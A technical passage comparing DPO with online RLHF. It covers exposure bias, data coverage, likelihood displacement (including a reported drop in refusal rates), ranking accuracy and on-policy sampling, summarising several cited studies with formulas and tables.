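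where $g_\theta$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The update is therefore teacher forcing on the preferred response and teacher forcing in reverse on the rejected one, with a shared weight $w$. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair. With $\beta = 1$, it is 0.09 once the preferred response has gained a factor of ten on the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

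One feature of preference learning that ordinary teacher forcing lacks is the rejected response. Teacher forcing raises the probability of the target tokens, but lowering the probability of a rejected response doesn't specify where that probability should go. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), training on rejected responses mainly affects the model's behavior on unfamiliar data, late in training, and may help DPO generalize better than SFT.

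The other is the reference model. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates. In offline DPO, the reference model enters the loss only through its probabilities for the two stored responses.

The prefix mismatch is smallest when the reference model generated the pairs. When the model that generated them is no longer available, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference model on the preferred responses, which brings it closer to the source of the data. DPO only partly fixes the objective mismatch. The labels are judgments of whole responses, but the loss measures the probabilities of stored texts, not the quality of what the model generates.

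### The same loss for very different models

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one comparison between two of them. The table shows two possible results of training with $\beta = 1$.

| | Preferred | Rejected | Unlabeled | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Result A | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.945 | 0.095 |
| Result B | 0.526 | 0.053 | 0.421 | 0.095 |

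In result A, the preferred response has become half as probable as before and the rejected one a twentieth as probable. The ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has increased tenfold, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(\log 10) = \log 1.1 = 0.095$. Result B has the same increase in the ratio and the same loss, but the preferred response is more than five times as probable as before.

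Which result is better depends on how good the unlabeled response is. By the formula for the ideal policy in the first section, B is exactly right if the unlabeled response is as bad as the rejected one, and A is exactly right if it deserves a reward 0.86 points higher than the preferred one. The comparison contains no information about the unlabeled response, so the loss can't distinguish A from B.

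A policy like A samples the unlabeled response about 95% of the time, so RLHF would at least score it, although a reward mismatch could make that score wrong.

### Likelihood displacement

Several research groups had noticed that DPO often makes preferred responses less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this *likelihood displacement*, which they define as happening when the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls along with the training loss. It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

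They studied the simplest case they could construct, in which a model read a statement and answered in one word whether it agreed. After SFT on the preferred words, they applied DPO to a single prompt with a single pair of words. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
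|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The model's only prefix in this experiment is the prompt, never its own output, so accumulating errors can't be the cause.

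Razin and colleagues trace the cause to how a model represents words. A language model turns the prefix into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token. The token's raw score is the inner product of the two lists. A DPO update moves the hidden embedding toward the difference between the preferred and the rejected token's lists, $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, so the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes in proportion to

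$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l} \rangle$$

plus an amount that is the same for all tokens.

Suppose, in an invented example, that the first number in each list measures how affirmative a word is, and that "Yes" is (1, 1), "No" is (−1, 1) and "Never" is (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (1, 0), which points toward affirmation. A step in that direction changes the raw scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

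For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings matters as well. Razin and colleagues measure it with a score they call CHES:

$$\Big\langle \sum_{k} h(y_w, k),\; \sum_{k} h(y_l, k) \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h(y_w, k) \Big\|^2$$

where $h(y, k)$ is the hidden embedding at position $k$ of response $y$. They sorted the pairs in a public dataset by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses lost. In the groups with low scores, the preferred responses became more probable. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict the loss.

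Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had two models answer unsafe requests twice each, marked refusals as better, and trained the models on the pairs with DPO. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals and so were very similar. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on other requests fell by similar amounts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised the refusal rates less than filtering did.

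Pairs written by the model itself were less safe to train on than pairs from elsewhere, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the prefix mismatch were to blame. Training on responses from a mixture of other models, labeled by human raters, caused no displacement and no fall in refusals. The models wrote their own pairs before DPO began, so those pairs were on-policy only at the start. A method that kept sampling during training would have sampled the harmful answers as they became common, and could have penalized them.

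### A lower loss without a better ranking

Preference-tuned models, including those trained with DPO, often give rejected responses a higher probability than preferred ones. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured *ranking accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability. Most preference-tuned models scored below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models scored 53–54% when the researchers averaged log-probabilities per token and 40–42% when they did not. Perfect training on people's true preferences would usually have given well over 90%.

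The loss compares each response with its own starting probability, so it can fall a long way before the order changes. Let $c = \log\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$, which is positive if the reference model ranks the pair wrongly. Chen and colleagues prove that the tuned model ranks the pair correctly only if its loss on the pair is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

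With $\beta = 0.1$, if the rejected response starts out ten times as probable as the preferred one, the loss must fall below 0.585 to reverse their ranking, which is easy to reach. But small differences per token add up over a long text. If the rejected response's tokens average 0.25 more log-probability and both responses have 200 tokens, then $c = 50$ and the loss must fall below 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest.

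Stored prefixes don't explain low ranking accuracy, because Llama 2 Chat, which Meta tuned with RLHF, scored as low as the DPO models. Ranking accuracy also doesn't directly measure quality. A long, good response can be less probable than a short, bad one simply because it has more tokens.

Another result in the same paper looks more like exposure bias. Early in DPO training, ranking accuracy rose together with the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's own responses to a baseline's. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy and the loss on test pairs kept improving, but the win rate fell. This resembles Arora and colleagues' finding that the loss on real text is a poor guide to errors on generated text. The similarity doesn't establish a common cause, however. If the stored pairs don't cover the responses a model now produces,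 the model can score well on those pairs and still write badly.

### What the training pairs have to cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, made this last possibility precise. They treat a whole response as a single choice and ask how much more often a policy may produce a response than the reference model that supplied the training pairs. *Global coverage* requires a constant $C$ such that

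$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

for every response and every possible policy. *Local coverage* requires this only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, so its constant is never larger and can be much smaller.

Suppose that training gets the rewards right on the reference model's responses, with a small average squared error $\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues prove that the tuned policy then falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most an amount proportional to

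$$C_{\text{global}} \sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_{\text{local}} \sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for RLHF}$$

They also prove that DPO needs the stronger condition, using an example with three responses. The reference model produces the first two half the time each and never produces the third. The first two have a true reward of zero, so the reference model is already ideal, and $\beta = 1$. If DPO makes the small error of learning an implicit reward of −0.01 for both, their probabilities become $0.5 \times e^{-0.01} \approx 0.495$ each. The remaining 1% goes to the third response, which does not appear in the data. Because the reference model never produces that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the policy has the worst possible score on the RLHF objective.

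RLHF avoids this because it applies the penalty to the policy's own samples. If the policy starts to produce the third response, training samples it and the penalty becomes enormous. Song and colleagues turn this into a general limit. The reference model pays no penalty, and the best policy has to do at least as well as the reference model. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, moving away from the reference model can gain at most $2R$ in average reward, so

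$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

Local coverage is then enough. This requires only samples and a reward model with bounded scores, not new preference labels. The guarantee can still be weak, because a policy with a modest KL divergence can make a few rare responses far more common.

Real language models give every response some probability, so $C_{\text{global}}$ is finite in practice, but it can still be enormous. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 0.1, the response has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and $C_{\text{global}}$ is at least $10^{100}$. Taken literally, DPO's guarantee is therefore useless for language. DPO still works because models generalize from one response to similar ones.

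Song and colleagues simulated this with 100 responses described by 16 shared features and preferences among only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and a reinforcement learning method made the preferred responses less probable, but this displacement was harmless because they also raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data. In a second simulation, the responses had no features in common. DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the preferences gave no information about which of those were good.

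Their practical remedy, HyPO, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on the model's own unlabeled samples. In a summarization test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's summaries to the reference summaries 50.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for DPO. The KL divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. Full RLHF with PPO had a higher win rate than HyPO in earlier work, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of DPO's disadvantage.

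HyPO doesn't settle whether the prefixes matter, because its penalty also trains the policy on prefixes the policy generates. In effect, the penalty uses the reference model as a teacher, as in on-policy distillation. This can discourage the policy from producing unfamiliar text, but it can't train the policy to recover from mistakes that the reference model would also make.

Coverage can also improve during training. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, compare DPO on a fixed set of pairs from the initial model with DPO on a fresh batch from the current model in each round. To bring the error in the model's parameters down to $\epsilon$, the two need numbers of comparisons that grow as

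$$\frac{C}{\epsilon^2} \ \text{ offline}, \qquad C \log \frac{1}{\epsilon} \ \text{ on-policy}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the initial model's responses cover what the ideal policy would need. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 times $C$ against 4.6 times $C$. Both methods have to pay for the poor starting point once. After that first batch, the on-policy learner samples from a better model, whose responses are more informative, while the offline learner keeps drawing on the original source. The offline figure is a worst case that no method can avoid, and the on-policy figure assumes a simple class of models and an annotator who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

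### Early tokens and the reward-generation gap

In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explicitly blame exposure bias. They argue that DPO gives too little weight to the first tokens of a response, where the model is least certain and a bad start can spoil everything after it. The loss adds up all the tokens equally, so hundreds of later tokens outweigh the first few. A model can then learn to separate two complete responses without learning to separate their openings.

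Their remedy, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. It assumes the better response is already better at that length. To check this, they had a model complete the shortened responses and scored the results with a reward model. The order stayed the same in 91% to 99% of pairs, depending on the dataset.

The table compares DPO with and without POET on AlpacaEval 2, where an automated judge compares responses with those of a baseline model. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses.

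| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 12.9 to 24.7 | 10.6 to 17.7 | −11% |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 16.9 to 28.4 | 14.4 to 21.4 | −15% |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 65.9 to 70.4 | 63.3 to 58.2 | −19% |
| Gemma-2-Instruct 9B | 78.4 to 79.7 | 76.1 to 72.2 | −13% |

The gains are largest for the two base models, which trained on pairs generated by other models, while the instruct models trained on their own generated pairs. Exposure bias would produce this pattern, but so would the instruct models' much higher starting scores, which left less room to improve.

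Comparisons with other methods suggest that length explains most of POET's improvement to DPO. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A preferred response of 300 tokens gains 3 and a rejected one of 100 tokens gains 1, so the loss falls although the model has learned nothing about quality. SamPO, an older method, removes this effect by scoring equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens from each response, with no emphasis on the start. It raised the Mistral model's score from 12.9 to 22.4, which is 80% of POET's gain. D²PO, which gives more weight to early tokens but doesn't equalize length, reached only 15.1. Cutting each response to half its own length reached 17.2.

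Length isn't the whole explanation, though. SimPO, a variant of DPO, already averages over tokens. SamPO did not improve its score (from 20.0 to 19.6), but POET raised it to 24.2.

POET also helped in safety training, where the first words of a response often determine whether the model refuses or complies. For the Mistral model, the share of safe responses to harmful requests rose from 45.2% to 82.1%. Xiao and colleagues warn that the method may not suit tasks such as mathematics, where the decisive difference may come at the end.

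POET still trains on stored prefixes, so it can't remove the prefix mismatch. At most, it reduces the harm by making a bad opening less likely. Xiao and colleagues did find that POET-trained models write better openings.

Early tokens also matter for a simpler reason. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on preference datasets with truncated responses. The table gives these models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

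| Share of each response kept | Trained on the Skywork dataset | Trained on the RLHFlow dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.9 | 66.0 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 72.2 |
| 40% | 76.4 | 69.7 |
| 33% | not given here | 62.4 |
| 25% | 69.9 | not given here |

A reward model scores finished text and never has to continue its own output, so it can't have exposure bias. It performs almost as well when half of each response is missing, which must therefore be due to the data. Annotators' choices are often predictable from the opening of a response, as when the first sentence answers the question correctly or incorrectly. DPO models likewise differ most from their reference models in the early tokens. Qi and colleagues regard this as a warning. Training on shortened responses can improve benchmark scores while leaving the later parts of a response poorly aligned with what people want.

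### Missing coverage or accumulating errors

Exposure bias does lasting harm only where coverage is poor, but poor coverage can do harm even when errors don't accumulate. Song and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both treat a response as a single choice, so errors can't build up across steps, yet offline training is still at a disadvantage. Razin and colleagues' one-word experiment shows a similar failure in real models.

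The two explanations imply different choices of data. If accumulating errors were the main problem, developers would need prefixes from the model itself. If coverage is the main problem, responses from other models can also help, as long as they include the kinds of response the tuned model might drift toward. The safety experiment supports the second view, because the pairs that protected the models came from other sources and usually had a clearer contrast between the two responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also reports that on-policy data may matter less than developers believe, though it confusingly calls the supposed benefit of such data "exposure bias".

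With responses from other models, DPO can also learn superficial habits instead of quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines datasets in which one fixed model always writes the preferred response and another always writes the rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. If the first uses headings in 90% of its responses and the second in 10%, choosing the response with headings, and guessing when both or neither have them, identifies the preferred response 90% of the time.

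Some of DPO's faults would remain even with perfect coverage. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong et al., 2025) proves that when DPO improves a model on prompts the model handles badly, it must also make the model worse on prompts where the model was already ideal, meaning that it kept the variety of human preferences. The loss pushes the model away from the reference model equally on every prompt, whether or not there is anything to correct.

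Errors could still accumulate in long responses. These experiments mostly cover single words, summaries and chat, where a model's own prefixes did little harm even before preference tuning. A direct test would measure a DPO-tuned model's errors after stored prefixes and after its own, and check whether the difference grows with length.

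## How much does training on the model's own responses help?

Preference tuning usually works better when the responses come from the model being trained. RLHF uses such responses throughout, so it also gives the model practice in continuing its own text. One conjecture is that much of RLHF's gain over SFT comes from this practice, which reduces exposure bias. On this view, people's preferences add little, because good example responses are already about as good as anything RLHF produces. Controlled comparisons mostly count against the conjecture for ordinary chat, but few of them separate the effect of continuing self-generated prefixes from the other effects of training on the model's own responses.

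At least five things change when a developer replaces stored responses with the model's own:

- The prefixes become the model's own, which is the change that bears directly on exposure bias.
- The labels come from a reward model or an AI judge during training, whereas people may have labeled the stored pairs.
- The responses stay fresh, because the program samples new ones as the model changes.
- Coverage shifts toward responses that the tuned model is likely to produce.
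- The rejected responses contain mistakes that the model currently makes, so making them less probable changes what it writes.

### The same comparisons, used online and offline

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, gave online and offline training the same loss and the same preference data. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and labeled the pairs in four public datasets. In offline training, a policy with 770 million parameters learned directly from those pairs. In online training, a smaller preference model, the same size as the policy, first learned from the pairs and then labeled new ones that the policy sampled. Both kinds of training used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

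$$\big(g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l) - m\big)^2$$

where $g_\theta$ is again the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, while this one is lowest when the gap equals a fixed target $m$.

The 11-billion-parameter model then compared each policy's responses with those of a strong baseline. Online training generally did better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model, and its best result was higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so a lack of offline tuning doesn't explain the gap. Better preference data doesn't explain it either, because all the preference information for both methods came from the same pairs.

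To test coverage, researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. When the pairs stayed in their original order, the new policy repeated the online run's updates and performed equally well. Shuffling them slightly did no harm, but performance fell once the order became random enough. With fully random order, the policy trained on the same responses and labels, but on most datasets it did little better than with ordinary offline data. Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the advantage of online training.

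Exposure bias could explain this result, because a policy that trains on shuffled data often sees prefixes from a much earlier or later stage of the run. But another experiment suggests a different cause. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the preferred response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as fresh data, even though the prefixes were just as mismatched. Mismatched prefixes therefore seem to do little harm by themselves. The rejected responses may be what needs to be current, because lowering the probability of a response that the policy has almost no chance of writing hardly changes its output. However, fine-tuning on preferred responses may also change the policy less over a run, in which case the order of the data would matter less anyway.

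Higher-quality responses did not make offline training match online training. When both responses in each pair came from the finished online policy, offline training barely improved on the SFT model. Pairing responses from a partly trained online policy with responses from the fully trained one did not help much either, although the two responses differed more in quality. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* describes a related finding from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), where a mismatch between the preference data and the model's original domain harmed DPO more than PPO.

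On Chat Arena, however, a dataset of comparisons between chatbots' answers, shuffled data worked almost as well as fresh data, even with IPO. Plain fine-tuning on the stored preferred responses matched online training there, and did slightly better when the policy was further from the SFT model. The order of the data also mattered less for larger policies. When the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters, the gap between fresh and shuffled data shrank considerably on two of three tasks, while the gap between online training and ordinary offline training narrowed more slowly.

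### How fresh the responses need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the responses. In *semi-online* DPO, they replaced the generating copy with the current model after a set number of training updates. In every condition, an answer-checking program labeled the mathematics responses and a reward model labeled the chat responses.

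| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new generator every 100 updates | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| DPO, new generator every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new generator every 5 updates | not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, new generator every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
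| GRPO, new generator every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of the best gain in mathematics and a little under half on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge responses to instructions. The rest of the gain required newer responses, sampled as the model trained. Text from other models can't explain the shortfall, because the offline responses also came from the model itself, as it was when training began.

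The responses could come from a somewhat older version of the model. On math tasks, generating them with a copy up to 100 updates old worked as well as using one refreshed after every update. On Arena-Hard, refreshing the copy every five updates gave better results than every ten. DPO and GRPO had similar results overall, so the choice of loss mattered less than whether the responses came from a recent version of the model.

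Since a model changes little in ten updates, these results are compatible with exposure bias, but they are equally compatible with changes in coverage. In mathematics, Lanchantin and colleagues formed each pair from one correct and one incorrect answer, and skipped a problem if the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect. If the starting model never solves a problem, offline DPO has no pair for it. An improving model may eventually solve the problem, which makes it usable for training. This benefit is separate from exposure bias, because it would exist even if every answer were a single token.

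Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) saw an effect even with shorter delays in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Their program sampled between 64 and 256 responses at a time and used 64 in each update, so the oldest responses came from a model at most three updates behind. With PPO, the larger batches still slowed learning on a task that rewarded short responses. The two studies' results may differ because Tajwar and colleagues tracked how quickly the reward rose, while Lanchantin and colleagues compared the best checkpoints from long runs.

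Reusing responses did less harm. PPO learned about as well with eight updates on each response as with one, probably because it limits the effect of responses that no longer match the policy. A method that fine-tuned on the best of several samples improved with two updates per response but got worse with many more.

### When the best responses are already likely

Tajwar and colleagues also built three tasks in which the reward depends only on length, to find out when fresh responses help.

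| Task | What earns the reward | Did fresher responses help? | Did offline DPO beat SFT on the preferred responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | Being as short as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Skew Length | The same, but the stored pairs contain mostly very short responses | Yes, with larger differences | Yes |
| Mode Length | Being close to the average length of 203 | Hardly | No |

In Min Length and Skew Length, the policy has to move toward responses that the reference model rarely writes, while in Mode Length the best responses are already common. The value of on-policy sampling therefore depended on how far the policy had to move. The policy could train on its own prefixes in all three tasks, but doing so made little difference in Mode Length. These tasks can't measure the harm that exposure bias does to the text itself, because a response can have the right length and still be full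 of errors. They do show that on-policy sampling can help for reasons unrelated to such errors.

The last column isolates the use of rejected responses. Offline DPO and SFT on the preferred responses both train on stored prefixes, but only DPO lowers the probability of the rejected responses. DPO also improved the reward more than SFT did on the realistic preference datasets AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. Online DPO, which combines rejected responses with fresh sampling, gave the best results in Min Length and Skew Length, while all the methods performed about equally in Mode Length.

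Tajwar and colleagues relate these results to the two directions of KL divergence that Huszár distinguished. They prove that RLHF and weighted fine-tuning on the policy's own samples both minimize a form of the reverse divergence from the ideal policy. The same kind of fine-tuning on a fixed dataset minimizes the forward divergence, so switching to the model's own responses changes the objective as well as the prefixes.

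### A small share of the model's own responses

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues added a small amount of on-policy data to a stored dataset. They started with an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from several other models. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, the SFT model wrote eight new responses. A reward model picked the best of the eight and compared it with the stored preferred response. The higher-scoring response became the preferred one in a new pair, and the other became the rejected one.

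The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, the SFT model scored 12.7.

| Stored preferred responses | No on-policy data | 10% on-policy | 20% on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Weaker | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

A small share of on-policy data raised the score by 4.9 points when the preferred responses were strong, but by only 1.9 points when they were weaker. The 1.9-point gain may be an overestimate, because Pan and colleagues elsewhere report a score of 26.7 without on-policy data for a dataset whose preferred responses have the same average quality score as the weaker set. Measured against that score, the gain would be 1.0 point. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. With strong preferred responses and 10% on-policy data, accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness,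 fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

Pan and colleagues present this as an experiment on exposure bias, but it does not isolate the effect of a prefix mismatch, because the new pairs also have new labels, different rejected responses and sometimes better preferred ones. The SFT model wrote all of its responses before DPO began, so they were on-policy only at the start. Raising their share from 10% to 20% brought no further gain.

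The quality of the preferred responses had a larger effect. When the rejected response was always the worst available, replacing low-quality preferred responses with the best ones raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the preferred response was always the best available, changing the quality of the rejected response moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. When Pan and colleagues kept the average quality gap between paired responses roughly constant, better preferred responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the preferred responses the same added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

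This seems to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that responses from a much better policy barely improved offline training. Pan and colleagues' policy was about ten times larger, and the responses in their most successful pairs differed greatly in quality. The studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors matters.

### When only the rejected responses are the model's own

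Pan and colleagues also studied a form of online DPO in which the preferred responses stay fixed and the current model writes the rejected ones. They prove that it is nearly the same as SFT on the preferred responses. The proof starts from the DPO gradient in the previous section, which gives both responses in a pair the same weight $w$. When $\beta$ is small, $w$ is close to 0.5 for every pair. The rejected response is a sample from the current model, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$ over such samples is zero, for the same reason that a baseline has no average effect in REINFORCE. The rejected responses therefore cancel out, which leaves the SFT gradient. A more exact calculation adds a KL penalty, so the gradient of the loss is approximately

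$$\frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( -\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big] \Big)$$

The approximation treats $w$ as linear in the gap $g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap of 5, it gives 0.375, close to the true weight of 0.378. With a gap of 20, it gives 0, but the true weight is 0.119, so the argument becomes less reliable as training widens the gap.

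The next table compares three ways of training on the same preferred responses. The offline DPO runs used the worst stored response as the rejected one.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 score, UltraFeedback data | AlpacaEval 2 score, Open Assistant 2 data |
|---|---|---|
| Further SFT | 35.8 | 18.7 |
| Offline DPO | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| Online DPO with fixed preferred responses | 37.6 | 19.0 |

As the theorem predicts, online DPO nearly matched further SFT. It did slightly better than offline DPO on one dataset and slightly worse on the other, so using the model's own text for the rejected responses had no consistent advantage.

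A model can thus train on its own prefixes throughout and learn almost nothing from them. If every response it writes gets the same label, the updates from those responses cancel on average, and the model learns only from the preferred responses. To learn from its own responses, it needs labels that separate the better ones from the worse ones, as in ordinary online DPO and RLHF.

The self-play method SPIN also pairs fixed preferred responses with generated ones, yet it clearly outperformed further SFT. SPIN generates the rejected responses only once per round, so they stop being samples from the current model as soon as training changes it, and they no longer cancel exactly. This may explain part of the difference.

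### Sampling where errors matter

Theory gives another reason to sample from the current model, one that doesn't involve prefixes. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, treat each response as a single choice, so errors can't accumulate from token to token. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, they define the error

$$\delta(y, y') = \big[r(y) - r(y')\big] - \beta\big[g_\theta(y) - g_\theta(y')\big]$$

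This is the true difference in reward minus the difference that the policy implies. They prove that the policy falls short of the best possible value of the RLHF objective by at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r,\; y' \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\delta(y, y')\big]$$

where $\pi_r$ is the ideal policy from the first section. An error about a response matters only to the extent that the ideal policy or the current policy would produce that response. Training on the current policy's responses helps to correct the errors that affect its output. Offline data may miss them altogether. In the idealized model of Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, DPO gives no training signal at all for a response outside its data.

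Shi and colleagues also ask which pairs make learning fastest. DPO learns from errors in the predicted probability that one response beats another. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference in reward into this probability, and it flattens as the difference grows. The same error $\delta$ in the reward difference therefore produces a weaker signal on a pair with a clear winner. The slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25 when the rewards are equal and 0.197 when they differ by 1. Drawing pairs whose rewards differ by 1 about 27% more often would compensate.

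They compare a uniform sampler, which draws all pairs equally often, with a mixed sampler, which draws extra pairs where the policy implies a large difference in reward. After $T$ updates with exact gradients, the largest error is at most

$$0.588^{\,T} \ \text{ for uniform sampling}, \qquad 0.611^{\,2^T - 1} \ \text{ for mixed sampling}$$

After five updates, the bounds are 0.07 and about 0.0000002. Real training uses noisy gradients, so mixed sampling is only guaranteed to reduce the error to a level determined by the noise.

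On-policy sampling doesn't by itself produce the faster rate. Shi and colleagues classify both offline DPO and ordinary on-policy DPO as uniform sampling, though the responses come from different models in each. Their own method draws some pairs from the current policy. In the remaining pairs, one response comes from a distribution that exaggerates what training has changed, and the other comes from a blend of the current and reference models.

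The table shows how often the tuned models beat the reference model on test prompts after three rounds.

| Source of the training pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement came from switching to the current model, which the faster rate doesn't explain. The bound on the policy's shortfall explains it better, because it gives more weight to errors on responses the current model produces. The reward model that labeled the training pairs also judged the results, so the figures measure how well each method optimized that reward model. People might rank the methods differently.

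### Judging may be easier than writing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online training succeeds even though it adds no information. Fitting a reward model to comparisons can only lose information, and sampling more responses from the policy creates none. They examine several explanations for this success and find the most support for one based on a *generation-verification gap*, which exists when good responses are easier to recognize than to produce.

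Suppose people prefer poems that rhyme. A reward model can learn this by comparing the ends of lines, which may take few examples. A policy has to plan each line so that it makes sense and ends in a suitable word. Offline DPO has to learn this harder skill directly from the stored pairs. RLHF first learns the simple rule, then uses the policy's own attempts to search for a way of writing that satisfies it. Swamy and colleagues attribute RLHF's advantage to restricting the search to policies that are optimal for relatively simple reward models.

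Under this explanation, sampling helps because the policy can learn from the judge about responses missing from the stored pairs, whether or not errors accumulate. If this is right, online training should have less of an advantage when judging is as hard as answering, as it may be for a question with a one-word answer.

Tang and colleagues' results are consistent with it. Their smaller preference models classified about 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The comparison is not entirely even, because a preference model processes both responses together and a policy scores each separately. The preference models also remained more accurate than the offline policies on responses from the online run, although they became less accurate as the online policy changed.

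Online policies classified fewer than half of the stored preference pairs correctly, while offline policies classified 60–70% correctly. The online policies still wrote better responses, so writing well did not require classifying these pairs accurately.

### How much could the prefixes explain?

In an experiment by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, training a model on its own responses with random rewards barely improved instruction following. Practice on its own text is therefore not enough to improve a chat model. A more plausible conjecture is that the gain comes from useful feedback on how the model continues its own prefixes. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because random rewards don't teach a model to continue those prefixes well.

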